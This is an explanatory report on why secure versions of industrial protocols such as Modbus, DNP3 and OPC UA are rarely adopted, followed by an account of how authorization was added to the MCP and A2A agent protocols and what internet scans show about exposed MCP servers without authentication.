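CIP Security does for EtherNet/IP roughly what Modbus Security does for Modbus. ODVA, the trade association that maintains EtherNet/IP, released it in 2015. It puts the existing messages inside TLS, or inside a related protocol called DTLS for the fast, repeated readings that don't travel over TCP. Devices can identify themselves with certificates or shared keys, and encryption is again optional. At first, CIP Security authenticated only devices. ODVA later added a profile for authenticating users, which can use OAuth tokens, but device makers are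 free to leave it out.

OPC UA is the best example of an industrial protocol that had security from its first version. The OPC Foundation began publishing it in 2006 to replace an older family of standards that depended on Microsoft Windows. Because it was new, its designers didn't have to preserve an old message format. OPC UA authenticates the program and the user separately. The client and server programs first authenticate each other with certificates and open a secure channel. The user then logs in over that channel with a password, a certificate or a token, and the server can decide what that user may do. Each request also has a field where the client can put the number of its own audit record, so an investigator can match the server's log with the client's.

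| | DNP3 Secure Authentication v5 | Modbus Security | CIP Security | OPC UA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the sender prove itself? | Shared key | Certificate | Certificate or shared key | Certificate |
| Can the device identify the user? | No, since the 2019 withdrawal | Only if each user has a certificate | With the optional user profile | Yes, if the server requires a login |
| Are commands encrypted? | No, unless the utility adds TLS | Optional | Optional | Optional |

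OPC UA's user login doesn't protect against a compromised client, which could send its own commands after the user logs in, just as a compromised DNP3 master could. OPC UA also includes a security mode called "None", in which programs neither sign nor encrypt their messages. A plant can therefore buy equipment that supports all these protections and run it with all of them switched off.

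## Why do most plants still not use the secure versions?

For most plants, the secure versions cost a lot now and bring much of their benefit only years later. The plant pays for upgrades, licences and certificates at the start, but its old devices stay on the network and still accept commands from anyone who can reach them. Firewalls and monitoring usually cost less, and they help protect the old devices too. This is a reasonable argument for leaving a working PLC alone, but a much less convincing one for a new plant. Even so, equipment makers report that very few new projects use the secure versions.

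### How many devices use TLS

For *Missed Opportunities*, Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned the whole IPv4 address space, about 3.7 billion addresses, between April and July 2021, looking for devices that answered in any of ten industrial protocols. They found 967,551 hosts, meaning devices or programs that replied correctly. TLS was available on 0.4 percent of the hosts with older protocols, where it was added later, and on 7.2 percent of those with newer ones. None of the 30,083 Modbus hosts offered it.

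| Protocol | Hosts that accepted plain connections | Hosts that offered TLS | Share with TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | 30,083 | 0 | 0% |
| DNP3 | 503 | 5 | 1.0% |
| IEC 60870-5-104 | 4,484 | 1 | 0.0% |
| EtherNet/IP | 1,613 | 111 | 6.4% |
| AMQP (newer) | 130,485 | 23,908 | 16% |
| MQTT (newer) | 291,344 | 39,061 | 12% |
| CoAP (newer) | 420,780 | 76 | 0.0% |

Across all the older protocols, only 323 hosts offered TLS. All but seven used EtherNet/IP or Tridium Fox, a building automation protocol, and the researchers judged five of the seven to be test systems. The 7.2 percent figure is weak evidence about plants, because nearly all of it comes from MQTT and AMQP. Ordinary internet services also use these two protocols, and cloud companies host many of the servers.

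By the study's counts, 30,553 of the 63,368 hosts that offered TLS also accepted connections without it. Only about 3.4 percent of all the hosts required TLS.

The scans could find only devices that answer on the public internet. Plants are not supposed to connect PLCs to the internet, so the owners in this sample may be more careless than average. A plant that runs Modbus Security behind a firewall would not appear. The scans could also have missed exposed devices with good security, since a Modbus Security server should refuse a certificate it doesn't recognize before the scanner can confirm what the server is. But such refusals can't have hidden many devices. Of the 8,279 hosts that answered with TLS on Modbus Security's port, none refused the researchers' certificate, and only 68 broke off the connection for unclear reasons.

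The evidence from inside plants is less precise but agrees. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies, says that "most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption". It adds that plants often switch off the secure versions they already have, to make equipment easier to connect or to keep it compatible with older devices. Dale Peterson (2025), founder of the S4 security conference, wrote that vendors report "a tiny percentage" of new projects choosing secure versions of Modbus, DNP3 and similar protocols. It is safe to say that few plants use the secure versions, but neither source gives a count, and nobody seems to know the percentage.

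Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, searched Shodan, a commercial index of connected devices, for fifteen protocols and found 68,243 OT devices on the internet. Some of these were decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers. The total isn't comparable with the 2021 count because it leaves out MQTT, AMQP and CoAP. The study also didn't count how many devices used TLS, so it can't show whether TLS use has grown since 2021.

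### OPC UA with its security switched off

OPC UA's users never had to wait for a retrofit, but many of them still ran it insecurely. Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020), in *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, scanned for OPC UA every week for seven months and examined the 1,114 servers that they found in the last scan. They found security problems on 92 percent of them:

- 270 servers (24 percent) offered only the mode called "None", so even a careful client could not have connected securely.
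- 280 servers (25 percent) offered security, but only with methods that OPC UA had deprecated in 2017 because they rely on SHA-1.
- 24 percent of servers had no access control.
- Several hundred devices shared one certificate, which makes it possible for one device to pose as another.

The 92 percent figure combines minor problems with serious ones. A server with an ageing algorithm is much safer than one that lets anybody in. More tellingly, 564 servers offered strong cryptography but only 16 required it. The rest also offered weaker options, perhaps to avoid shutting out older clients.

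Default settings probably matter a lot. In the 2021 scans, all 111 EtherNet/IP hosts with TLS accepted only recommended encryption methods. Dahlmanns and colleagues attribute this to the vendor's choice of settings. The owner of an OPC UA system has to make many such choices, and a plant engineer in a hurry to connect two machines will be tempted to pick whichever setting works first.

### What operators told CISA

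In February 2026, CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*, a study based on interviews with owners and operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture. Such interviews can reveal the reasons for a decision but can't measure how common each reason is. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, the operators wanted authentication, especially signing, because it stops an intruder from issuing commands in another device's name, but they objected to what adopting it would require.

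Cost was one of the main barriers. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally, and some manufacturers also charge a licence fee. The plant may also need faster hardware, staff training and a system for managing certificates. GovWin's *Contractor Implications of CISA's OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) describes another case from the study, in which an owner had to remove a whole system after the vendor of its proprietary technology went out of business. An owner with that experience has good reason to be wary of security features that only one company supports.

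Most of the operators found certificates hard to set up and maintain, and they needed outside contractors to do it. It was often unclear whose job this was. The plant's operators look after the devices, a security team looks after the certificates, and neither is fully responsible for renewing a PLC's certificate before it expires.

In a plant, an expired certificate could cause a device to discard a critical safety message, such as an order to shut a valve, whereas on an office network it usually just triggers a warning on a screen. Some operators therefore considered ignoring expiry dates at first and enforcing them later, when they trusted the system more.

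CISA argues that signing without encryption is generally safer in this respect, because an expired certificate won't stop operations if the messages remain readable. This is true only if the receiver accepts messages that fail the signature check and raises an alarm instead of discarding them. The plant then keeps running, but until the certificate is renewed, the alarm is its only protection against forged commands. This compromise is harder to make with Modbus Security, because a device checks the certificate when the TLS connection opens. If the device enforces expiry dates, it will refuse the whole connection, with or without encryption.

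Operators also worried about delay. IEC 61850, a family of standards for electrical substations, limits some protection messages to 3 milliseconds from end to end, and devices with slow processors might not be able to sign and check a message in that time. The concern is legitimate for those messages, which can open a circuit breaker before a fault damages equipment. But on a slow DNP3 line, where a long frame takes seconds to send, a few milliseconds of cryptography would add little to the delay.

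Many operators turned down the secure versions partly because they assumed that secure communication required encrypting everything, which would stop their engineers and monitoring tools from reading the traffic. They could have used the secure versions with encryption turned off.

Plants have been able to choose secure versions for slightly less time than CISA says. In a passage that MeriTalk quotes, the agency wrote that these versions "have been available for over two decades". The oldest, OPC UA, was about 20 years old at the time, and Modbus Security was only seven. A plant that bought a Modbus PLC in 2017 had no standard secure version to ask for, and that PLC may run for many more years.

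### Why everyone waits

Lock-in occurs when changing a protocol costs each user more than that user gains, and it can persist even if all users would be better off once everyone had changed. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) explains how this happens, drawing on several slow changes to the internet's own protocols. A change goes most smoothly when each party's benefits exceed its own costs and a party that changes alone still gains something. More commonly, the benefits exceed the costs only after many others have changed, so each party has an incentive to delay.

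A PLC manufacturer that adds secure Modbus has to pay for programming and testing, and perhaps for a better processor. Few customers ask for it, because their control software may not support it. Software companies have little reason to add support while so few PLCs can use it. A plant owner who wants secure Modbus has to find a PLC and control software that both support it, then pay for certificates. If the manufacturer recovers its costs through a licence fee, customers who want the feature pay extra, which further discourages demand.

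Official standards don't encourage buyers to choose the secure version either. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) notes that ordinary Modbus over TCP/IP is part of IEC 61158, an international standard for industrial networks, whereas only the Modbus Organization defines Modbus Security. If a buyer asks for equipment that meets the international standard, a supplier can therefore meet that request with the insecure version.

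Protocols also become technically harder to change as they age. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, explain that designers often leave room for later additions by including a version number or a field with reserved values. In the early years, programmers concentrate on getting basic messages to work and put off the code for handling additions. Nobody notices the faults in that code until someone sends a new value and some receivers crash or drop the connection. Even with TLS, some programs failed when new values appeared in a field that lists signature methods.

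Using one of the reserved values of the Modbus protocol identifier today could cause problems with any PLC, gateway or firewall that has only ever received zero. Modbus Security avoids this by using a separate port. Thomson and Pauly add that developers are much less likely to adopt a change that makes their product less reliable, even if only in rare cases. Plant engineers are likely to be even more cautious, because they may have to shut down production to fix a fault.

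Reserving a field for security would therefore not have been enough. Thaler gives the example of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. Its designers included a "security" field without a clear idea of how anyone would use it, and this caused problems later.

### Two hundred devices, eight replacements a year

Suppose a waterworks has 200 PLCs that each last 25 years, and it replaces the eight oldest every year. From now on, it buys only PLCs that support the secure protocol. The second column of the table shows how many PLCs without that support remain. The third shows what happens if the waterworks keeps buying the old kind for another five years before switching.

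| Year | Old PLCs left, secure purchases from the start | Old PLCs left, secure purchases from year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 160 | 200 |
| 10 | 120 | 160 |
| 15 | 80 | 120 |
| 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 25 | 0 | 40 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

After ten years of buying secure equipment, 60 percent of the PLCs still accept commands from anyone. The control centre has to exchange unauthenticated commands and readings with them until the last one is replaced in year 25. A waterworks that started replacing its PLCs in 2018, when Modbus Security came out, would finish in 2043.

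Each new PLC can refuse plain commands from its first day if everything that needs to talk to it supports the secure version. That includes the control software, the engineers' laptops and the program that stores past readings. If one of these doesn't, the waterworks will probably leave the old port open on the new PLCs as well. Thaler warns that an attacker who finds two protocols in use can choose the weaker one or pretend not to understand the stronger one. The control software therefore needs a list of the devices that must use TLS, so it doesn't accept a plain reply from someone posing as a new PLC.

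The waterworks could instead change everything at once, which Thaler calls a "flag day". A plant has one owner who can order this, whereas nobody can give orders to all the internet's users. The obstacle is the cost. If upgrading a PLC costs as much as buying one, as it did for some of CISA's interviewees, upgrading all 200 would use up 25 years of the normal replacement budget. The waterworks would also have to stop and retest the equipment that each PLC controls.

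A sensible compromise is to replace the most dangerous PLCs first, rather than the oldest. If 24 of the 200 control the chemical dosing and the main pumps, the waterworks could secure them in three years without buying more than eight a year. It would have to discard some PLCs early and keep others past their planned age, and the remaining 176 would still be a problem. But the worst accidents would become less likely much sooner than you would expect from the table.

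### Replacing devices or adding gateways

A quicker retrofit is to leave the old PLCs in place behind gateways, which accept commands over TLS and pass them on without it. Operators in the CISA study called this "wrapping" the old protocol, and CISA considers it the next best solution where a device can't use a secure protocol. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* describes a related approach that puts an OPC UA server between insecure devices and the rest of the network.

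If one gateway can serve 20 PLCs, the waterworks needs ten gateways, and it could probably install them within a year or two.

| | Replace the PLCs | Add gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cover all 200 | 25 years at the normal rate | Perhaps one or two years |
| Purchases | 200 PLCs, eight a year | 10 gateways, plus the usual PLCs |
| Where protection ends | At the PLC | At the gateway |
| Can the PLC check the sender? | Yes | No |
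| Main weakness | PLCs still waiting for replacement | Any intruder behind a gateway, or in control of one |

An intruder who gets behind a gateway can still command all 20 PLCs. Putting fewer PLCs behind each gateway reduces the damage but requires more gateways, and one gateway per PLC might cost nearly as much as replacing the PLCs. The gateway also holds the keys that let it reach the control centre, and Thaler notes that a translator in the middle of a connection is an attractive target.

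A gateway also removes much of the reason to replace the old protocol. With one in place, a new plain PLC works just as well as a new secure one and may cost less, so the waterworks could still be buying plain PLCs in 25 years. Thaler recommends that any plan for such a translator include a plan for eventually removing it. The waterworks could prepare for this by replacing worn-out PLCs with secure ones, even though the gateways make them seem unnecessary.

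Despite these drawbacks, gateways are the better choice for most working PLCs. Twenty-five years is too long to leave a network open, and a gateway blocks the largest group of possible attackers, everyone on the other side of it. But gateways are a poor reason to buy new PLCs without authentication.

### The case for segmentation and monitoring

Many operators would rather spend the money on segmentation and monitoring than on secure protocols. Segmentation means dividing a network into zones and limiting what can pass between them, so that a computer in the accounts department can't reach a pump. Monitoring means recording the traffic and looking for anything unusual. Help Net Security reports that operators in the CISA study found the costs of both easier to predict and justify than those of secure protocols.

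The case for firewalls and monitoring is strong. One firewall protects all 200 PLCs as soon as it is installed, and nobody has to stop a pump or renew a certificate on a PLC. Authentication also doesn't help once an intruder has taken over the control centre's computer, whereas monitoring might reveal that the computer is behaving oddly.

Recent attacks also support the operators' case. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and were not separated from the rest of the network. A utility in that position should fix those problems before it considers certificates.

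In January 2024, a cyberattack on an energy company in Lviv, Ukraine, cut off heating in sub-zero weather. The security company Dragos links the attack to malware for Modbus devices and to equipment exposed on the internet. Dragos says the energy company's plant served over 600 apartment buildings and recovery took almost two days. Ukraine's security service, however, told The Record that "more than 600 households" lost heating and hot water and that service was quickly restored.

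Either remedy might have helped in Lviv, because PLCs that check the sender can reject a stranger's commands and a firewall can block them. The incident shows how much harm unauthenticated commands can do, but not which protection a plant should buy first.

Segmentation protects devices only while the barrier holds. Rodda and Mavroudis call it a pragmatic strategy, because changing the devices may be prohibitively expensive, but also a single point of failure, with defenceless devices behind it. Barriers fail when someone connects a laptop to both networks, or when a contractor's remote access stays open after the job is done. According to GovWin, the CISA study cites attackers, including groups working for the Chinese state, who have repeatedly got into supposedly segmented US field networks.

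Monitoring normally raises an alarm after the PLC has obeyed the command. Forged commands are also hard to detect, because plain Modbus messages look the same whoever sends them. Dale Peterson compares OT security to Venice, a city of beautiful buildings on a weak foundation. Monitoring and segmentation are among the buildings, and they offer little protection once an attacker reaches the devices underneath.

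The two approaches are compatible, and the disagreement is about what to do once the basic barriers are in place. CISA recommends starting with remote access, firmware uploads and changes to a device's control program, where a forged message could do the most harm. As GovWin describes the plan, operators first sign messages but don't encrypt them or reject any that fail the check. This step doesn't directly protect the plant, but it lets operators find faulty clocks and expired certificates before they can block a safety message. Operators can then start rejecting messages that fail, one part of the network at a time.

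Old equipment explains much less about new plants, which have no old PLCs to replace and where engineers can install and test certificates before production starts. They may still lack compatible software or anyone to manage the certificates, which would help explain the tiny percentage that vendors reported to Peterson. Whatever the reason, a plant that installs plain Modbus PLCs in 2026 and keeps them for 25 years will still be relying on its firewalls in 2051.

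## What security did MCP and A2A start with, and what has been added?

MCP got an authorization scheme less than five months after its first version, while Modbus users waited 39 years for TLS. The maintainers have tightened the scheme in all three revisions since then, but it is still optional, and many of the strictest rules in the specification apply only to developers who use the scheme. A2A gives agents a standard place to publish how callers must log in, but an agent's owner can leave it empty.

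### Why MCP started without authentication

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic. In Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026), Soria Parra recalls being frustrated by copying code and documents into a chat application and copying the answers out again. The first design was "local only". The application started the MCP server as a program on the user's computer, and the two exchanged text directly. A login between them would have achieved little, because the server already had full access to the computer.

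The same reasoning had justified Modbus on a private cable, and it was just as sound while the connection stayed local. But the version of MCP Anthropic published in November 2024 also let clients reach servers over HTTP, using a method that Model Context Protocol (2025) replaced the following March. Anyone who used that method had to arrange their own security. In *Authentication*, a thread on the project's GitHub site, one user who wanted to share a server with colleagues concluded that the only immediate solution was to put a proxy in front of it.

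According to an early reply in the thread, the team had thought about authentication, but "definitely not enough to bake something into the spec yet". DNP3's committee had put the problem off for a similar reason, its complexity. MCP's creators also wanted any client to work with any server, while OAuth mostly relies on the parties knowing each other in advance. A developer normally registers an application with each service by hand, which isn't practical when a user can connect an assistant to a server that its developer has never heard of. Soria Parra says that the team had to add to OAuth to make this work.

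MCP's creators also told the podcast Latent Space that the client application, and through it the user, should have full control of everything that happens over MCP. This is a reasonable principle, but it puts many of the safeguards in the client, where a server can't verify them.

### Five revisions in 21 months

Each revision is named by its date. The table shows the main security duties each one added. Duties involving tokens or OAuth apply only where a server uses authorization.

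| Revision | New for clients | New for servers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No authentication rules | No authentication rules |
| 2025-03-26 | Get a token through OAuth 2.1 and send it with every request | Refuse requests without a valid token |
| 2025-06-18 | Name the server that each token is for | Refuse tokens issued for other servers |
| 2025-11-25 | Get the user's consent before installing or running a local server | Name any missing scope when refusing a request (recommended) |
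| 2026-07-28 | Check who issued an authorization response, and keep separate credentials for each issuer | Refuse requests whose HTTP headers contradict the message |

In March 2025, a new authorization scheme (Model Context Protocol, 2025) required encrypted connections for logging in and collecting tokens. It also recommended dynamic client registration, in which a client automatically registers with an unfamiliar authorization server and receives an identifier. One flaw was that clients had to look for the authorization server at the MCP server's own web domain. Parecki (2025) pointed out in *OAuth in MCP* that this rule forced the MCP server to be its own authorization server as well.

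A company that already had a login system could connect it, but each MCP server then had to issue its own tokens and track which company token each one depended on. Even a developer who only wanted to offer a search tool had to write a lot of code that was easy to get wrong. Before the scheme was drafted, people in the GitHub thread, including staff of the login company Auth0, had suggested treating MCP servers as ordinary protected services. Later revisions did so, and an MCP server now only has to publish the address of an authorization server, which somebody else can run.

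The **June 2025** revision tied each token to one server. Suppose a user approves a token for a calendar server, and the company's mail server accepts it too. A dishonest calendar server could then use the token to read the user's mail. Under the revision, the client must name the intended server when it asks for approval and when it collects the token, and the server must check that the token is meant for it. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, wrote more than a year later that developers still widely omitted both steps.

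Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes a new way for clients to identify themselves, the Client ID Metadata Document, added in November 2025. With dynamic registration, a client could register under any name. With the new method, the client's identifier is a web address, from which the authorization server downloads a file that lists the client's name and the places where it may receive login results. An impostor that copies the address can't change the file. The protection is weaker for a desktop application, which receives login results at an address on the user's computer, where another program might be listening.

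The same revision included an instruction for clients to get explicit consent before installing or running a local server. Soria Parra compares a local server to any other downloaded package, which can do anything once it runs. This consent may therefore matter more than any part of the OAuth scheme.

In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* described the June revision as still more widely implemented than the November one.

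Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) confirms the release of MCP's fifth revision on 28 July 2026. The biggest change was the removal of sessions. Previously, a server could give each client a session identifier when they first connected, and the client had to repeat it in every later message. Now each request contains everything the server needs. The maintainers mainly wanted to let a service spread requests across many computers, but the change also removes an identifier that an attacker could have stolen and used.

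A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model a basket number, and the model passes it back with the next call. Developers still have to check that the basket belongs to the user the token identifies, because a number in a model's text can leak or get mixed up.

MCP's creators had defended sessions on Latent Space because they expected AI applications to depend on them increasingly. Removing sessions meant breaking compatibility with every earlier version. Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026) says the change "needed a clean break", and the maintainers don't intend to make such breaks regularly. MCP was better prepared for this one than DNP3, whose designers left out a version number to save a byte. Every MCP request now includes a version number, and a server that doesn't support that version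 returns a specific error.

July's revision also made six changes to authorization. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that OAuth specialists have known about all of them for years. The most useful is probably a check on the issuer, the authorization server that a response comes from. An MCP client may be connected to dozens of servers that use different authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of these could try to trick the client into handing over a login code issued by an honest one. The client must now record which issuer it is dealing with and compare that with the name in the response.

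The check has a gap because authorization servers are only recommended (SHOULD), not required, to include their name. If a server omits its name and hasn't announced support for the feature, the client continues anyway. The maintainers expect to require the name in a future revision.

Finally, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* deprecates dynamic client registration in favour of the web-address method, 16 months after MCP introduced its authorization scheme. Clients can still use dynamic registration with authorization servers that don't support the new method.

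### One authorization, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant to open a report on a file server that the assistant has never used. Under the current revision, Model Context Protocol sets out the following sequence:

1. The client sends its request without a token. The file server refuses it with HTTP error 401 and gives the address of a small file about itself. It should also name the scope that the request needs, such as `files:read`.
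2. The client downloads that file, which names an authorization server.
3. The client downloads a second file, this time about the authorization server. It contains the addresses for logging in and for collecting tokens. The client records the issuer's name.
4. The client identifies itself with its web address. The authorization server downloads the client's description and checks the return address, where it will send the result of the login.
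5. The client makes up a random secret and keeps it. It then opens the login page in the user's browser, passing along a scrambled version of the secret, the scopes it wants and the file server's address.
6. The user logs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code and, if it follows the recommendation, its own name.
7. The client compares that name with the one it recorded in step 3. If they differ, it stops.
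8. The client sends the code, the original secret and the file server's address to the authorization server. The authorization server checks the secret against the scrambled version and returns an access token.
9. The client repeats its first request with the token attached. The file server checks that the token is valid, that it was issued for this server and that it covers the request. Then it returns the report.

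The secret in steps 5 and 8 is part of a protection called PKCE. Someone who intercepts the code in step 6 can't exchange it for a token, because the secret never passed through the browser.

The user takes part only in step 6. After that, the client can use the token for any number of calls until it expires. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the client get new access tokens without asking the user again. If the assistant later needs `files:write` to change the report, the client asks the user to approve the old and new scopes together. This preserves earlier permissions, but it means that a token's permissions tend to accumulate.

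A local server that the host starts on the user's computer SHOULD NOT follow this scheme and should instead take its credentials from the computer's settings. In practice, the credential is often an access key that the user has pasted in.

### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

Approving each server separately suits a person at home but is tedious in a company. A new employee may have to go through the login sequence for dozens of services, and the security team cannot control what each person approves. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced on 18 June that an extension to address these problems was stable.

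With the extension, the employee logs in to the AI application once, through the company's identity provider, which already handles staff logins. When the application needs to use an MCP server, it sends a request to the identity provider, which checks the employee's groups and role against the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, the identity provider issues a signed statement of who the employee is and what they may access. The application exchanges this statement for an ordinary access token from the MCP server's authorization server, without the employee seeing a consent screen for that server.

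This gives a company one place to set its rules and one record of who received access to what. It also keeps employees from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Modbus Security offers nothing similar, since each PLC manufacturer designs its own format for access rules. The drawback of central control is that employees no longer decide which servers their assistant can reach, and may not notice which ones it can.

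When someone leaves the company, an administrator can cancel their access centrally. The identity provider can then refuse to issue new statements, but an access token that the employee's application already holds could keep working until it expires, unless the MCP server's side cancels it too. The Model Context Protocol's developer guide, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, is therefore probably too optimistic in stating that the cancellation takes effect immediately.

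Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. According to Model Context Protocol, clients that support it include Anthropic's Claude applications and the code editor Visual Studio Code, and Figma, Atlassian and Linear support it on their servers. The identity provider, client and server must all support the extension before a company can use it. The same coordination problem slowed the adoption of secure Modbus, but here a few large software companies could update their own products within months. The extension is "never active by default", so companies that don't turn it on will continue to use individual approvals.

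### "Authorization is OPTIONAL"

The July 2026 MCP specification contains a sentence unchanged since March 2025: "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." A server that supports authorization over HTTP SHOULD conform to the specification's authorization scheme. The scheme's MUST requirements, such as rejecting invalid tokens, therefore apply only if the developer chooses to implement it.

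The maintainers don't require authorization, although they could have done so and exempted the cases where OAuth is a poor fit. Requiring it would be pointless for a local program and a nuisance for a public weather service.

The NSA reached a similar view of MCP as a whole in May 2026. It compared MCP to early web protocols, whose flexible designs left many decisions to developers, and judged MCP's security "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". This assessment was based on the November 2025 revision and predates the July one.

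The July revision of MCP addresses some of the NSA's complaints. The NSA had warned that sessions could be stolen, and the protocol no longer has sessions. It had also objected that MCP reverses the usual roles by letting servers make requests of clients. A server can now do this only while it is handling a request from that client. But the NSA's main judgement still holds, because authorization remains optional and the revision didn't add the access roles or message signatures that the agency found missing.

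July's revision is still the current one. The project's roadmap, updated on 16 November, now sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next revision, instead of December 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also identifies a basic limit of the present scheme, which "assumes a person with a browser at consent time". An agent that runs overnight on a company's servers has nobody to click "approve", so developers fall back on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) made agent identity one of five priorities. The planned work includes a standard way for agents to prove their own identity and a method that would make a stolen token useless without a matching key.

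### A2A and its agent cards

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now oversees both protocols. Because A2A was meant for agents run by different companies, its designers couldn't assume that everything would run on one computer. They used existing web login methods without requiring a particular one. An agent published the methods it accepted, and callers obtained their credentials outside A2A and sent them in HTTP headers.

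The agent publishes this information in its "agent card", a file at a standard address on its web domain. The card also lists the agent's skills and the addresses where it accepts tasks. A caller can therefore look up how to log in before it sends a task, whereas an MCP client usually gets this information when a server refuses its first request.

But a card doesn't have to contain any login methods. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, marks the fields for the agent's name, description, version, capabilities and supported interfaces as "Required", but not the field for security schemes. An agent that accepts tasks from anyone can therefore publish a valid card, much as an open MCP server can conform to the authorization page.

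Version 1.0 was out by 17 March 2026, according to *A2A Protocol Technical Update* (2026). Two of the protocol's maintainers, in the summary of their talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon (2026), called it the first stable release and acknowledged that it broke compatibility with version 0.3 in some places. The A2A Protocol project's list of changes includes three that affect security:

- **Signed cards.** The specification now defines how to verify a card's signature. Two programs can write the same card with different spacing or field order, which would normally spoil the signature, so both sides first convert the card to one standard form.
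- **Mutual TLS.** An agent can state on its card that callers must present a certificate, as clients do in Modbus Security.
- **Newer OAuth methods.** A user can approve access on a separate device, which helps when the agent has no browser.

Card signatures are optional, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes. A missing signature matters little when a caller downloads a card over an encrypted connection from the agent's own domain, because the domain's certificate already shows where the card came from. A signature is much more useful when the card comes from a registry or another intermediary, which could have changed the address or removed a login requirement. A caller can refuse unsigned cards, but then it can't use honest agents whose owners haven't signed theirs.

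The signature also covers only the card, not the tasks and results the agents exchange afterwards. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed to let agents work together without revealing their plans or tools. A company that gives a task to a supplier's agent can verify who published the card, but the card doesn't show whether that agent will pass the task to a third company, or what permissions it will pass on.

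## How many agent servers are deployed without authentication?

Thousands of MCP servers on the public internet answer requests from anyone. The best estimate comes from Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University, who reported in May 2026 that 40.55 percent of 7,973 live servers had no authentication. Nobody knows the share among all MCP servers, because scanners can't reach the ones on people's own computers or inside company networks. Published counts of exposed servers range from 492 to over 21,000, largely because researchers searched in different ways and counted different things.

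### The first scans

Researchers find MCP servers with a program that sends the opening message of an MCP connection to a web address and checks whether the reply has the right format. If it does, the program requests the list of tools. Most researchers stop there because calling a tool on a stranger's server could change something or expose private data. Such a scan can show that a server offers a tool called `execute_sql`, but not that the tool works or is connected to a real database.

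Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes an early scan by the security company Knostic in 2025. The team ran more than 100 search filters on Shodan and identified 1,862 MCP servers. They checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without a login. However, the team was looking for servers that answered an unauthenticated opening message, so a server that required a login at the start was unlikely to be in the sample.

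TrendAI's *MCP Security*, from July 2025, gives a much lower number, 492. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, counted only servers with neither client authentication nor encryption, so an open server that used HTTPS would not be counted. The 492 servers offered 1,402 tools, and at least eight servers could manage cloud resources, including deleting them.

That December, *It’s 2 AM. Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, by Cruz at Bitsight, reported roughly 1,000 servers without authorization. Bitsight knew of hundreds of millions of web endpoints, too many to test, so it tried three common paths on only the likely ones, such as those with "mcp" in their hostname.

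The largest count is in *MCP Servers on the Internet* by Censys, a company that scans the whole internet. Censys had found 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 IP addresses by 28 April 2026, four days after it started looking. By 6 May the total was over 21,000. The number of servers surely didn't grow by two-thirds in eight days, so most of the increase must have come from finding servers that were already online.

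Every service in the Censys count answered without a login, though some may require a key before they run a tool. About 90 advertised a tool with a name like `run_command`, and 1,141 advertised nothing. Censys judged that one server, which seemed to expose a company's production database settings, was most likely a decoy or a test.

### The Fudan University study

Zhou and colleagues searched Shodan and a similar index called FOFA for text typical of MCP. After removing duplicates, they had 28,715 candidates. They sent each an opening message and kept the 7,973 that returned a valid reply. Two researchers then checked a random sample of 100 and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

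| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

This is much better evidence than the earlier scans, because the sample includes servers that require a login. The open share could still be too high, because some well-protected servers answer the opening message with only a login error and may have been excluded by the validity check. More than a third of the OAuth servers that the researchers later examined closely were duplicates of others in the sample, and the same may be true of the open ones.

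The researchers examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

### How 2,428 OAuth servers became 119

Zhou and colleagues also wanted to know whether the OAuth logins were sound. They limited the test to servers with dynamic client registration, because registering a test client by hand with every other server would have taken too long. That left 1,118 servers, from which they removed:

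- 387 duplicates
- 316 behind strict company access controls
- 207 that failed to connect or run properly
- 50 that advertised automatic registration but didn't support it
- 32 that turned out to need no authentication
- 7 that returned a login result before the user had done anything

The remaining 119 are unrelated to Knostic's 119. Goldberg's team checked whether servers would list their tools without a login, while Zhou and colleagues tested servers that had a login.

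The researchers went through each login with an ordinary MCP client while their software examined the traffic and tried altered requests. The software raised 379 alerts. They confirmed 325 of them by hand and found at least one flaw in every server.

| Type of flaw | Servers affected |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
| The server does not enforce PKCE | 81 |
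| The consent page doesn't show where the login result will go | 72 |
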